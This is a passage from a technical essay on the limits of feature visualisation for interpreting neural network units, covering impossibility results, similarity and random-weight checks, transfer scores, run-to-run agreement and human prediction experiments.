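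A case with a single input $x$ shows how the proof works. Let the minimum be 0, at $x=0$, and the maximum 1, at $x=1$. The function $f_{\text{late}}$ stays at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The function $f_{\text{early}}$ climbs in a straight line to 1 at $x=0.5$ and stays there. At $x=0.5$ the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. A decoder receives the same information about both, so it has to make the same prediction for both, and every number is at least 0.5 away from 0 or from 1. (The flat stretches mean that the extreme points are not unique. Tilting them very slightly would fix this and barely change the result.)

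Theorem 2 covers an easier task, which is to say whether the activation at a given input is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let $m$ be the midpoint, and let $\mathbf{1}_{f>m}$ equal 1 wherever the activation is above $m$ and 0 elsewhere. Then for every decoder and every $f$ that is not constant, some $f'$ with the same extremes satisfies

$$\|\mathbf{1}_{f'>m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f'))>m}\|_\infty \ge 1,$$

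which means that the decoder puts at least one input on the wrong side. (The published statement prints a different norm, but its proof uses this one.) A single wrong input might not matter much. However, $f_{\text{late}}$ and $f_{\text{early}}$ are on opposite sides of the midpoint for every $x$ between 0.25 and 0.75, so any decoder is wrong about at least a quarter of all inputs for one of them.

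Under both theorems, every decoder is badly wrong about at least one of the functions that share a visualisation. No theorem could show that every function is unpredictable, because a decoder may happen to guess the right one.

### Which features appear and which matter

A simpler pair of functions makes the practical problem easier to see. Let $a$ and $b$ be numbers between 0 and 1, and compare

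$$u(a,b) = 0.9a + 0.1b \qquad\text{and}\qquad v(a,b) = 0.1a + 0.9b.$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have their minimum of 0 at $a=b=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $a=b=1$, so their visualisations are identical. But at $a=1$, $b=0$, $u$ gives 0.9 and $v$ gives 0.1. Any single guess for the output at that input is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them, and a guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.4 for both.

Let $a$ measure how clearly an image shows a dumbbell and $b$ how clearly it shows an arm. The unit $u$ depends mostly on dumbbells, while $v$ depends mostly on arms and would respond only weakly to a dumbbell lying on the floor. Activation maximisation returns an arm holding a dumbbell for both units. The image correctly shows that both features raise the activation, but it doesn't show which one the unit mostly depends on.

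The same applies to the house detector, with $a$ for the triangle and $b$ for the square. The theorems concern inputs that vary continuously, whereas a motif is either present or absent. The example still works for graphs because it needs only the corners of the square of possible $(a, b)$ values.

A maximising image omits more information about a unit when the unit has more inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values in an image, each between 0 and 1, plus a constant. In the maximising image, every pixel with a positive weight has the value 1 and every pixel with a negative weight has the value 0, so the image shows the sign of each weight. The difference between the unit's maximum and minimum outputs gives the total size of the weights, because $f_{\max}-f_{\min} = \sum_i |w_i|$, but neither it nor the image shows how that total is divided among the pixels.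 A pixel whose positive weight accounts for half the total has the value 1, as does a pixel whose positive weight accounts for a millionth of it.

### Which assumptions help

A user who knows something about the function in advance can rule out some candidates. Geirhos and colleagues considered increasingly strong assumptions about the function. They treated exact and approximate prediction separately, but the answers are the same, so the table below combines them.

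| What the user knows about $f$ | What this means | Can the user predict its value? | Can the user tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any function | No | No |
| Neural network | Layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions | No | No |
| Trained neural network | The best possible predictor for some distribution of data | No | No |
| Lipschitz, with known constant $L$ | The output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any input | No | Only for small $L$ |
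| Piecewise affine | Made of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| Monotonic | Raising the inputs never lowers the output, or never raises it | No | No |
| Convex | Never above the straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | A weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
| Affine, one input | A straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | The same output everywhere | Yes | Yes |

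"No" means there is no guarantee, except in a few special cases. The two classes with a "Yes" in both columns are trivial, because a function whose minimum and maximum are equal is constant, and two points determine a straight line.

The Lipschitz entry depends on the size of $L$. With one input and extremes of 0 and 1 at the two ends, $f_{\text{late}}$ and $f_{\text{early}}$ each have a slope of 2 where they climb. If $L$ is 2 or more, knowing it does not exclude these functions, so the impossibility stands. If $L=1$, the function must be a straight line, and the user can predict it exactly. Values between 1 and 2 help partially. With $L=1.5$, for example, the user can tell which extreme is closer for any $x$ below 1/3 or above 2/3, but not for those in the middle.

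This exception holds only for functions of one input. The functions $u$ and $v$ both have $L=1$, the smallest constant that allows a rise from 0 to 1 across the unit square, yet they differ by 0.8 at one corner. Image classifiers are also unlikely to have small constants, because an almost invisible speckle can sharply raise an activation.

With one input, convexity lowers the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter, because a convex function can't rise above the straight line between its extremes. But $u$ and $v$ are also convex, and they force an error of 0.4.

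Affine functions of several inputs have more special cases. With two inputs, the extremes lie at corners of the unit square. If the corners are adjacent, only one input affects the output, and the user can recover the function. If they are opposite, the user knows only how much the two inputs contribute together. *Don't trust your eyes* claims in its appendix that a minimum at $(0,0)$ always identifies the function. This is wrong, since $u$ and $v$ are counterexamples, but correcting it strengthens the negative result.

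The appendix also notes that a penalty on the search could make affine functions predictable. For example, maximising the activation minus $a^2+b^2$ gives $a=0.45$, $b=0.05$ for $u$, and $a=0.05$, $b=0.45$ for $v$. Each feature appears in proportion to its weight, because the search increases it only until the penalty starts to grow faster than the activation. So a penalty can reveal which features matter, as well as distort the result. But not every prior does this. If a generative model always draws arms and dumbbells together, then $a=b$ in every image it can produce, and $u$ and $v$ are identical on those images. For functions in general, even a known penalty doesn't restore the guarantee, because the search then maximises another unknown function, $f$ minus the penalty.

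### From the worst case to real networks

These results rule out a guarantee, but they don't measure how often people who rely on visualisations are wrong. A decoder fails the criterion if it is badly wrong about a single input, so an explanation that was right about nearly all natural photographs could still fail.

The "trained" class is also broader than its name suggests, because it contains every network that would be the best possible predictor for *some* distribution of data. Any distribution is allowed, and the proof uses one with uniformly random inputs and labels that match the desired function. The theorem therefore doesn't show which functions emerge when engineers train a standard network on photographs, or whether the troublesome networks are common.

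Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that training would never produce. Their reply is reasonable, and the dumbbell example supports it, because a classifier could easily come to rely on either of two features that usually occur together. Estimating how often this happens would require a theory of which functions training tends to find, which they leave as an open problem.

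Experiments with people show that visualisations carry some usable information. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, participants predicted which of two occlusions would change a unit's activation more. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualisations and 60% with no pictures, though other kinds of picture worked about as well. This is compatible with the theorems, because an observer can do well on the functions they encounter without doing well on every function in the class. *Don't trust your eyes* adds that an observer who beats chance on one function must do worse on another with the same visualisation. If training rarely produces that other function, the loss may be small in practice, but nobody can yet tell from the visualisation alone which of the two functions it came from.

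Geirhos and colleagues also tried to link the theory to human performance by testing whether simpler units are easier to interpret. They studied 84 units of Inception-V1, an image classifier. For each unit, they ran activation maximisation from the 20 photographs that activated it most, and measured how much the direction of the gradient turned from one step to the next. Less turning in the early steps correlated with better human predictions (rank correlation −0.36, $p=0.001$), but the correlation weakened when they included later steps. A second measure of linearity, based on how far the search strayed from a straight path, showed no correlation (0.02, $p=0.86$). They call the evidence preliminary. The link also does not follow directly from the theorems, which rule out a guarantee even for affine functions.

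The worst case matters most when the developer has a motive to mislead. A company under audit chooses the network, and it could build one whose visualisations are unrelated to its normal behaviour. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on visualisations alone, even if they are usually accurate for honestly trained networks. The auditor would at least need to run the model on inputs that the company had not selected.

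### Adding other evidence

The theorems assume that the user has only the two extremes, and defenders of feature visualisation have more reason to reject this assumption than any other. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, which introduced MACO, attributes disappointing results in earlier human experiments to unrealistic images and the "isolated use" of the technique. *Sparks of Explainability* gives the same explanation and includes the work of Geirhos and colleagues among the criticisms.

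The theorems would still apply if the images were more realistic. A photograph of an arm holding a dumbbell is realistic, and it is the maximum for both $u$ and $v$. The MACO paper acknowledges that a realistic image need not explain the network, and that showing a spurious feature may require an unnatural image.

The complaint about isolated use is stronger. One extra measurement, the activation for a dumbbell on the floor, distinguishes $u$ from $v$. The disagreement is smaller than it may seem, since Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend in a short summary of their work using visualisations to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. The important issue is which additional evidence would settle the question.

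Natural exemplars are the most common addition, and their activations are part of the network's normal behaviour. But the impossibility argument extends to them, because two functions can agree on their ten most activating images and differ sharply on images close to those. In the dumbbell example, a photograph of a dumbbell alone gives $u$ an activation of 0.9, while photographs that also show an arm can reach 1.0. The top ten may therefore show only arms holding dumbbells, even if the dataset includes many dumbbells on the floor. Showing images from the whole range of activations, with their values, would be more informative than showing only the top.

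Several visualisations of the same unit can help if the search is made to produce different images. Repeating the plain search on $u$ would produce the same maximum every time. But if the search also rewards variety, it will tend to vary whatever reduces activation least. Removing the arm lowers $u$ by only 0.1, whereas removing the dumbbell lowers it by 0.9, so the arm should appear in some images and not others while the dumbbell remains. In the same way, the varied images of the supposed dog's head suggested that the unit responds to fur. This is good evidence about what a unit's activation depends on, but it relies on the search finding the right variations, and a few images cannot cover every input.

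Sampling from a distribution, as Zhou and colleagues do, changes the problem more fundamentally. Suppose that the four combinations of dumbbell and arm, each either present or absent, are equally common in natural images, and that $\beta$, the weight on the activation, is 5. For $u$, about 37% of the samples would show a dumbbell without an arm, and fewer than 1% an arm without a dumbbell. For $v$, these figures would be reversed. In principle, the sampled distribution $q_\beta$ and the distribution of natural images $p$ together determine the activation $s(x)$ on every natural image up to a constant, since their formula rearranges to

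$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)} + \log Z(\beta)\right).$$

In practice, people see a few samples from an approximate model. If natural images never show a dumbbell without an arm, the samples won't either, so $u$ and $v$ will look the same again.

Guarantees do become possible when the user asks about average behaviour on natural data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove one for verbal descriptions of units. They test how well each concept in a fixed list $C$, such as "cat", matches a unit's activity on $n$ images drawn independently from the same distribution. One measure of the match is accuracy, the proportion of images on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured accuracy of every concept in the list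 is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value on that distribution. For 1,000 concepts, 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1 percentage point. If a visualisation has suggested a single concept, and the team tests only that one on 1,000 fresh images, the margin is about 4 points. The number of pixels does not enter the formula, because the guarantee concerns the average over a distribution and not the worst input.

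The result is about descriptions checked against real images, so it doesn't make a synthesised picture more reliable, but it does show how to test a hypothesis that came from one. The choice of measure needs care, because agreement can come almost entirely from images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. This happens in one simulation by Yan and colleagues, where a unit and a rare concept agree on 95% of images even though the unit is active on about 55 images without the concept for every one with it. A stricter measure, which counts only images where the unit is active or the concept is present, gives a match of under 2%.

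The guarantee also covers only the listed concepts and the distribution that supplied the images. Yan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model with a unit that supposedly detects cloudy areas in the lung but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If the test images all came from that hospital, and the markings appeared mainly on scans of patients with pneumonia, "lung opacity" could score well. The score would be an accurate estimate for that hospital's scans, but not evidence about scans from a hospital without the markings.

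## Measurements inside the network

Researchers can feed a synthesised image back through the network, as they would a photograph, and record how every unit in every layer responds. They can also repeat the search with a different starting point or different weights to see what changes. The impossibility theorems apply to all of these measurements, but the measurements need few resources and no human participants, and each can expose certain kinds of artefact.

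### Activation strength

The simplest measurement is the activation that the search reached. A low value means that the search failed and that we can probably learn little about the unit from the image. A high value means that the search succeeded, but the image may still be nothing like the inputs that normally activate the unit.

A study of a model that predicts brain activity illustrates the difference. TRIBE v2 takes the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, and predicts the response that a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, searched for still images that would maximise the predicted response in each of seven visual regions. Neuroscientists already know roughly what these regions respond to, so the pictures could agree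 or disagree with something outside the model. The search maximised

$$\bar{y}_{\text{target}} - \bar{y}_{\text{rest}} - 0.001\,\|S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{y}_{\text{target}}$ is the average predicted response in the chosen region, $\bar{y}_{\text{rest}}$ is the average everywhere else, and $\|S\|^2$ is the total strength of the waves that make up the image. Without the second term, the search tended to find images that drove many regions at once.

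The images matched expectations fairly well. For the early visual areas V1 to V4, they progressed from dense fields of small edges to curves two to three times as large, as neuroscientists would predict. For a region that responds to motion, the search produced streaks resembling a long-exposure photograph, although it could only make still images. All five runs for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, produced facial features. The results for the region that responds to places and scenes were less clear, with parallel straight lines but nothing that obviously looked like a building or a landscape.

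The predicted response of the face area was −0.020 for random noise, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face, 0.080 for a photograph of a face, and 0.339 for the synthesised image. The predicted response to the synthesised image was about four times that to the photograph, though the exact ratio means little because Bladon and Bent used only one drawing and one photograph. An image that was merely a good example of a face would presumably score near 0.080. The rest of the response must come from something the photograph lacks, which could be exaggerated facial features or texture that nobody would associate with a face.

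We can't tell which from the activation alone. The search reached an activation of 0.343 in colour and 0.339 in greyscale, but the colour image had a fine pink and teal texture over the face that Bladon and Bent consider adversarial. The image with the highest activation was also not clearly the most face-like. In their main figure, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face the method had produced, and they recommend choosing representative images by eye. This makes the figure easier to read but favours the expected answer. The face result is therefore weaker evidence than the progression from V1 to V4, for which they mention no such replacement.

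Recording how an image affects *other* units is more informative. The image for V3 produced a predicted response of 0.251 in V4 but only 0.179 in V3, so it can hardly show what V3 in particular responds to.

Very high activations also occur with both clear and muddled images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, synthesised images for units inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. One channel, whose images mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation. A sparse-autoencoder feature whose images clearly showed diagonal strokes reached 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4. Both exceeded the normal range by a similar factor, so a reader could not use it to decide which image to trust.

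It helps to aim for a natural activation level instead of the highest possible one. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method in their comparison to roughly the level reached by the four photographs that activated a feature most. This prevents a method from looking better just because it produced higher activation. Matching activation levels doesn't establish what the unit responds to, since their four very different pictures produced nearly equal activations.

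### The similarity check

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a test that uses the layers below the chosen unit. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units in those layers. If a visualisation of the "cat" output shows what the network uses in those photographs, the visualisation should activate many of those units too.

The test takes one layer, lists all its activations for each of two inputs, and computes the Spearman correlation between the lists, which is the correlation between their rank orders. Averaging over many pairs gives three numbers: $r_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ for two photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ for a visualisation and a photograph of its class. The normalised score is

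$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, with the invented values $r_{\text{same}} = 0.50$, $r_{\text{diff}} = 0.30$ and $r_{\text{vis}} = 0.34$, the score is $0.04/0.20 = 0.2$. The score is low because nearly all of the raw correlation of 0.34 is similarity that any two photographs would have.

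Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to Inception-V1, using ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes. They visualised class outputs because training makes each of these units selective for one class, so the correct answer is clearest there. They left out photographs the network misclassified. They also compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because a full comparison across all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years.

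The score stayed near zero through the first two-thirds of the network. In many of these layers, the response to a photograph of a cat was no more similar to the response to a "cat" visualisation than to the response to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose in the last third. Replacing the Spearman correlation with two other measures of similarity led to the same conclusion.

The rise in similarity towards the end offers limited reassurance. The search maximised the final unit, which it could only do by changing the layers just below. An explanation can also be useless despite similarity in a late layer, as with the two molecules from *GIN-Graph* that closely matched the average embedding of their class. Geirhos and colleagues caution that a higher correlation in the later layers does not mean the activations arose along the same paths.

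The score becomes unreliable when $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ are close together. If they are 0.32 and 0.30, an error of 0.01 in $r_{\text{vis}}$ changes the score by 0.5. The published analysis excludes layers where the gap is below 0.01 and smooths the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so it is better evidence for the broad trend than for the score of any single layer.

### What a low score means

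A visualisation might differ from a photograph for good reasons. It doesn't need a background or realistic lighting, and omitting these to show only the distinguishing features of a cat, for example, could make it a better explanation. If so, a low score would not necessarily indicate a problem.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a layer's response to a photograph is the sum of three unrelated parts: one common to all photographs, which accounts for a share $g$ of the variance; one specific to the class, which accounts for a share $c$; and one unique to the photograph, which accounts for the rest. With ordinary correlations, this gives $r_{\text{diff}} = g$ and $r_{\text{same}} = g + c$. An ideal visualisation that produced only the class-specific part would have a correlation of $\sqrt{c}$ with a photograph of the class. The table applies this to two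 invented layers.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all photographs, $g$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Specific to the class, $c$ | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| $r_{\text{same}}$ | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| $r_{\text{diff}}$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $r_{\text{vis}}$ | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Score | −2.5 | 1.3 |

The ideal picture scores very low in the early layer, where most of what photographs have in common is unrelated to their class. A low score in the early layers is therefore poor evidence of an artefact. In the late layer the ideal picture scores above 1, because the photographs differ in their individual details and each matches the ideal picture better than it matches the others.

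Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features. Their argument is about the middle and upper layers, where units respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts. If a visualisation activates the "cat" output without activating the units that respond to paws and ears in photographs, it activates that output in some other way. A mismatch in those layers is harder to excuse than one in low-level features, and the two-thirds of the network where the score stays near zero seems to include some of them.

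They also tested whether visualisations fail simply because they are unlike the training data. They recomputed $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ on photographs from a newer version of ImageNet, on which standard models lose roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, and from NINCO, which contains only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. A modest shift away from the training data therefore doesn't explain the result. But both sets contain photographs with ordinary backgrounds, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. A more direct control would be to cut real cats out of their photographs, place them on plain grey, and compute their score. If the cut-outs also scored near zero in the middle layers, the check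 would be measuring missing backgrounds.

Another weakness is that the correlation gives every activation in the layer equal weight, whether or not it affects the chosen unit. A picture could therefore match photographs, or differ from them, mainly in activations that don't affect the unit. Weighting each activation by its relevance to the unit would reduce this problem, but the result would then depend on the method used to estimate relevance.

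Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be trustworthy. The calculation above suggests that it is necessary only in layers where the class-specific part is large. To show why it is not sufficient, they give the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass. A unit has learned to respond to grass, but its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. This picture would pass easily because it would activate the same units as the photographs do, yet it would hide the fact that the cow is irrelevant. Natural exemplars pass the check almost by definition and would mislead in the same way. The check can therefore flag a picture that is unlike anything the network normally processes, but it can't detect a realistic picture that misleads.

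The paper also recommended that anyone proposing a new visualisation method run the check, but this does not seem to have become common practice. The main evaluations of three methods from 2025 and 2026, those of *VITAL*, Zhou and colleagues, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski, rely on other measures. The closest equivalent is a map in *VITAL* of how ResNet50's penultimate layer represents images of five dog breeds. Visualisations made with the older Fourier technique all landed on a single point far from the images of real dogs, whereas VITAL's landed in the middle of the correct breeds. Visualisations from DeepInversion, which also matches statistics of real activations, landed among the correct breeds too, although people would struggle to see a dog in them.

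A good similarity score for VITAL would need careful interpretation, because its search pushes activations in certain layers towards those of real photographs. For ResNet50, matching the outputs of only the first and last blocks was enough to produce high-quality images. The layers in between would make a fairer test, since the search did not directly match their activations.

### Random weights

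An explanation can also fail by depending too little on the network. Researchers met this problem earlier with saliency maps, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed for it. One replaces the trained weights with random values, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. The explanation should change substantially in both cases. Two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the random-weights check, so their maps had little to do with what the network had learned.

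*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a network's layers one after another, starting at the output, and computed the rank correlation between each new saliency map and the original. The correlation fell below 0.5 once the classification layer was random, then levelled off. The paper notes that a map that only traces edges can look coherent even when it is unrelated to the decision.

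For feature visualisation, the equivalent is to run the same search, with the same prior and settings, on a copy of the network with random weights. The evaluator should then check whether the random network's pictures look just as meaningful as the trained network's, not merely whether they differ, because even the speckle from an unconstrained search changes with the weights. If a diffusion model produces an attractive dog for a random unit, an attractive dog for a trained unit is weak evidence that the unit detects dogs. The same control would work on graphs. A generator that draws complete houses for a GNN with random weights has learned to draw houses from its training graphs, so its houses are not evidence about the trained GNN.

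Training on shuffled labels gives a stricter test. Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs labelled "horse" at random. If the visualisation of its "horse" output shows a horse, the horse almost certainly came from the prior or a text prompt.

These controls can show that a picture comes from the prior or from the architecture. They miss artefacts that depend on the trained weights, including most adversarial texture, because such texture changes or disappears when the weights change. They can also miss a prior that only adds to features the network rewards. If a generator adds a square whenever the GNN rewards a triangle, the resulting houses may disappear when the trained weights are removed, and the explanation would pass even though the square is irrelevant.

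Comparing several trained networks provides some of the same information. In *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) synthesised images for randomly chosen neurons in five vision transformers that shared an architecture but differed in their training. In the later layers, CLIP's neurons seemed to respond to recognisable things, DINOv2's to complex abstract shapes, and those of the other three networks to textures. The architecture and search method were the same throughout, so these differences should come from the weights, although only a small number of neurons were shown. The similarities are harder to interpret, because the low-level patterns in the early layers of all five networks could reflect either what the networks had learned or what the search produces in the early layers of any such network. An untrained transformer would help to distinguish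 these explanations. Ramtoula and colleagues included one when they measured how useful each layer's activations were for classification, but not when they compared images.

### Realism and transfer

Many papers on new methods score how realistic the images are. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, the plausibility score measures how close a visualisation is to real images of its class. Another common score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the distribution of a classifier's activations for synthesised images with that for real ones. A lower FID means a closer match.

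These scores detect speckle and other gross departures from real images, but a strong prior improves them whether or not it is faithful. The MACO paper left methods with learned priors out of its comparison because they would inevitably score better. The scores also apply only to class outputs, because an internal unit has no agreed set of real images for comparison. *VITAL* reports a much better FID than MACO on all five networks it tested, but acknowledges that FID is aligned with what its own search optimises.

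A *transfer score* measures how often a second network recognises the class in images synthesised for the first. *VITAL* used CLIP as the second network. The table gives the percentage of class visualisations that each network assigned to the correct class.

| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 | by CLIP | Recognised by DenseNet121 | by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
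| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.9 | 58.7 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 70.6 |

MACO's low figures show that an image can raise a class's score without the network assigning it to that class, because the scores of other classes can rise more. DenseNet121 recognised every DeepInversion image, but in the transfer test CLIP recognised only one in ten. Most of the image features DenseNet121 relied on were therefore probably specific to that network, which a test on DenseNet121 alone would not have revealed.

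VITAL does far better, but its high transfer scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look, because its search for a class output matches activations from real photographs of that class, which contain everything CLIP needs to recognise it. On ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's images and 64.8% of the real photographs. Images that are easier to recognise than real ones are unusually typical of their class, but they may not show what ViT-L-16 relies on.

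Even a correct explanation can have a low transfer score. For the classifier that relies on a watermark to recognise horses, a faithful visualisation of the "horse" output would show the watermark, and CLIP would not classify it as a horse. The classifier's own accuracy on the picture would be high and the transfer score low, as with an artefact. A low transfer score should therefore be investigated further, for example by adding the watermark to ordinary photographs. Since a high score mostly shows that the picture is plausible, someone looking for defects may learn more from the pictures that fail to transfer.

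### Agreement between runs

Most searches start from random noise generated from a number called the *seed*. If different seeds lead to different pictures, at least part of each picture reflects the starting point.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski made five images per unit with fixed seeds. Because a diffusion model works in many steps, they first found the steps at which a unit was most often active and then ran a separate search for each step. One raw channel gave butterfly-like shapes at one step and noise that varied with the seed at two others. A sparse-autoencoder feature gave diagonal strokes for every seed and at every step they examined. The real images that activated this feature had little in common except a diagonal composition, which a viewer could easily have missed without the synthesised images.

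While adjusting the method, they obtained a shape like a house for one channel. The same shape appeared for unrelated channels when they used the same seed. This suggests varying both the seed and the unit. Changing the seed for a given unit shows which parts of a picture are stable. Changing the unit while keeping the seed shows which parts are artefacts unrelated to the unit, even if they resemble the feature someone is looking for.

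The five runs might agree because they started from similar images. Every search in this study began from an image that the diffusion model had generated while the researchers artificially strengthened the chosen unit. Without these starting images, the searches produced noise for every unit tested. This explanation seems unlikely for the diagonal feature, since its starting images had no consistent diagonal structure. It's a greater concern for a feature whose final images looked like faded flowers, because strengthening that feature had already generated a clear picture of flowers before any search.

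The search settings affect the image as well as the random seed. For another feature in the same study, the search first produced a muddy texture resembling a crowd. With stronger random transformations, it produced cables, which also appeared in real images that activated the feature. This agreement favours the cables, and repeating the first search with more seeds might only have produced more crowds. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose their settings by visual quality and reported the better of two noise settings for each feature, so their published images give an optimistic view of how often the method works.

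Runs can disagree because a unit responds to more than one thing. A unit that responds to both cat faces and cars should produce different pictures from different starting points, and a search that always returned cats would be less faithful. Consistent pictures can also be hard to interpret. In the TRIBE v2 study, the images for the scene region were the most consistent, but Bladon and Bent were least confident about what they meant.

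Repeating the visualisation does not protect against tampering either. In one network that Geirhos and colleagues modified, all the units in a layer produced nearly identical visualisations, unrelated to their behaviour on photographs. Starting the search from a real photograph instead of noise still produced the same misleading picture.

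## Prediction experiments with people and machine judges

People are supposed to learn something from a feature visualisation. Prediction experiments, unlike the measurements so far, involve someone interpreting one. If the pattern shown matches the pattern the unit learned, participants who have seen the explanation should predict the unit's responses to new images better than chance.

### Choosing between two photographs

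*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design that most later studies follow. Participants see *reference images* that explain a unit, with strongly activating ones on one side of the screen and very weakly activating ones on the other. Between them are two *query images*, which are new photographs from ImageNet, one among those that activate the unit most and the other among those that activate it least. Participants pick the query image they think activates the unit more and rate their confidence on a three-point scale. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

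The units were channels from many layers of Inception V1. Some trials used synthetic references, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and others used natural exemplars, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline. The ten people in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, 92% with natural exemplars, and close to 50% with no references. Natural exemplars also made them more confident in their correct answers and about 3.7 seconds faster.

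In the first experiment, units that *Feature Visualization* had picked out as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant. A second experiment, with 23 participants, tested whether expertise and the number of reference images affected the result. People with experience of neural networks did no better than people without it. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. With nine reference images at each extreme, as in the first experiment, they were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The accuracy for synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, under nominally the same conditions, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

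People did far better with synthetic images than without them, so the images clearly carried some information. It's less clear that natural exemplars better explain what a unit responds to. The natural references and the correct query came from the same collection of photographs and the same end of the activation range. If all nine references show dogs and one of the queries shows a dog, the choice is easy, even for someone who doesn't know whether the unit responds to eyes, ears or fur. A synthetic image of fur might isolate the right feature and still be harder to match to a photograph.

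In the dumbbell example, a participant who believes unit $u$ detects arms will choose correctly every time, because the photographs that activate it most strongly show both an arm and a dumbbell, and those that activate it least show neither. A participant can therefore be perfectly accurate on extreme photographs and still be wrong about what the unit detects, as long as the feature they have in mind usually occurs with the real one.

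### Covering part of a photograph

One way to separate features that occur together is to remove one of them. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, the researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit, placed a plain 90 × 90 pixel square at every position in turn, and kept the two versions in which the activation fell most and least. Participants saw both versions alongside nine reference images and had to choose the version that activated the unit more.

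This tests causal understanding in the sense that the participant has to predict the effect of an intervention. Someone who thinks that $u$ detects arms will now choose the wrong version, because covering the dumbbell lowers the activation far more than covering the arm does. Advocates of feature visualisation had claimed that it was better than photographs for this kind of question, because a synthetic image can show an eye without the rest of the dog, which photographs usually include.

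The study recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of those who passed attention checks. As references, separate groups of 50 saw synthetic images, natural exemplars, a mixture of the two, natural exemplars blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or nothing.

Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images (the paper's abstract gives 68%), between 66% and 67% with the three alternatives, and 60% with no references. People can evidently guess which part of a photograph matters to a network without knowing anything about the unit. Two simple rules were each right 63% of the time, slightly more often than the group without references. One was to choose the version that left the main object visible, and the other was to choose the version where the square covered the plainer patch.

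The no-reference group changes how we should read the other figures. Compared with chance, 67% looks like a gain of 17 points, but most of that gain has nothing to do with the visualisations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, accordingly defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

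For the synthetic images, this is about 7 points. A simple model gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that the references reveal the answer in a share $k$ of trials and that participants otherwise do as well as they would without references. If $a$ is the accuracy with references and $b$ the accuracy without them, then

$$a = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

With $a=0.67$ and $b=0.60$, $k$ is 0.175, or about one trial in six. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, where $b$ was close to 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.64 for synthetic images and 0.84 for natural ones.

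The advantage of natural exemplars disappeared in the occlusion task. This fits the idea that much of that advantage came from matching one photograph to another, since both queries now showed the same photograph. But synthetic images did not show the expected advantage either. The most puzzling result is that people scored only about 67% with blurred exemplars, even though these directly marked the patch that mattered most in each reference.

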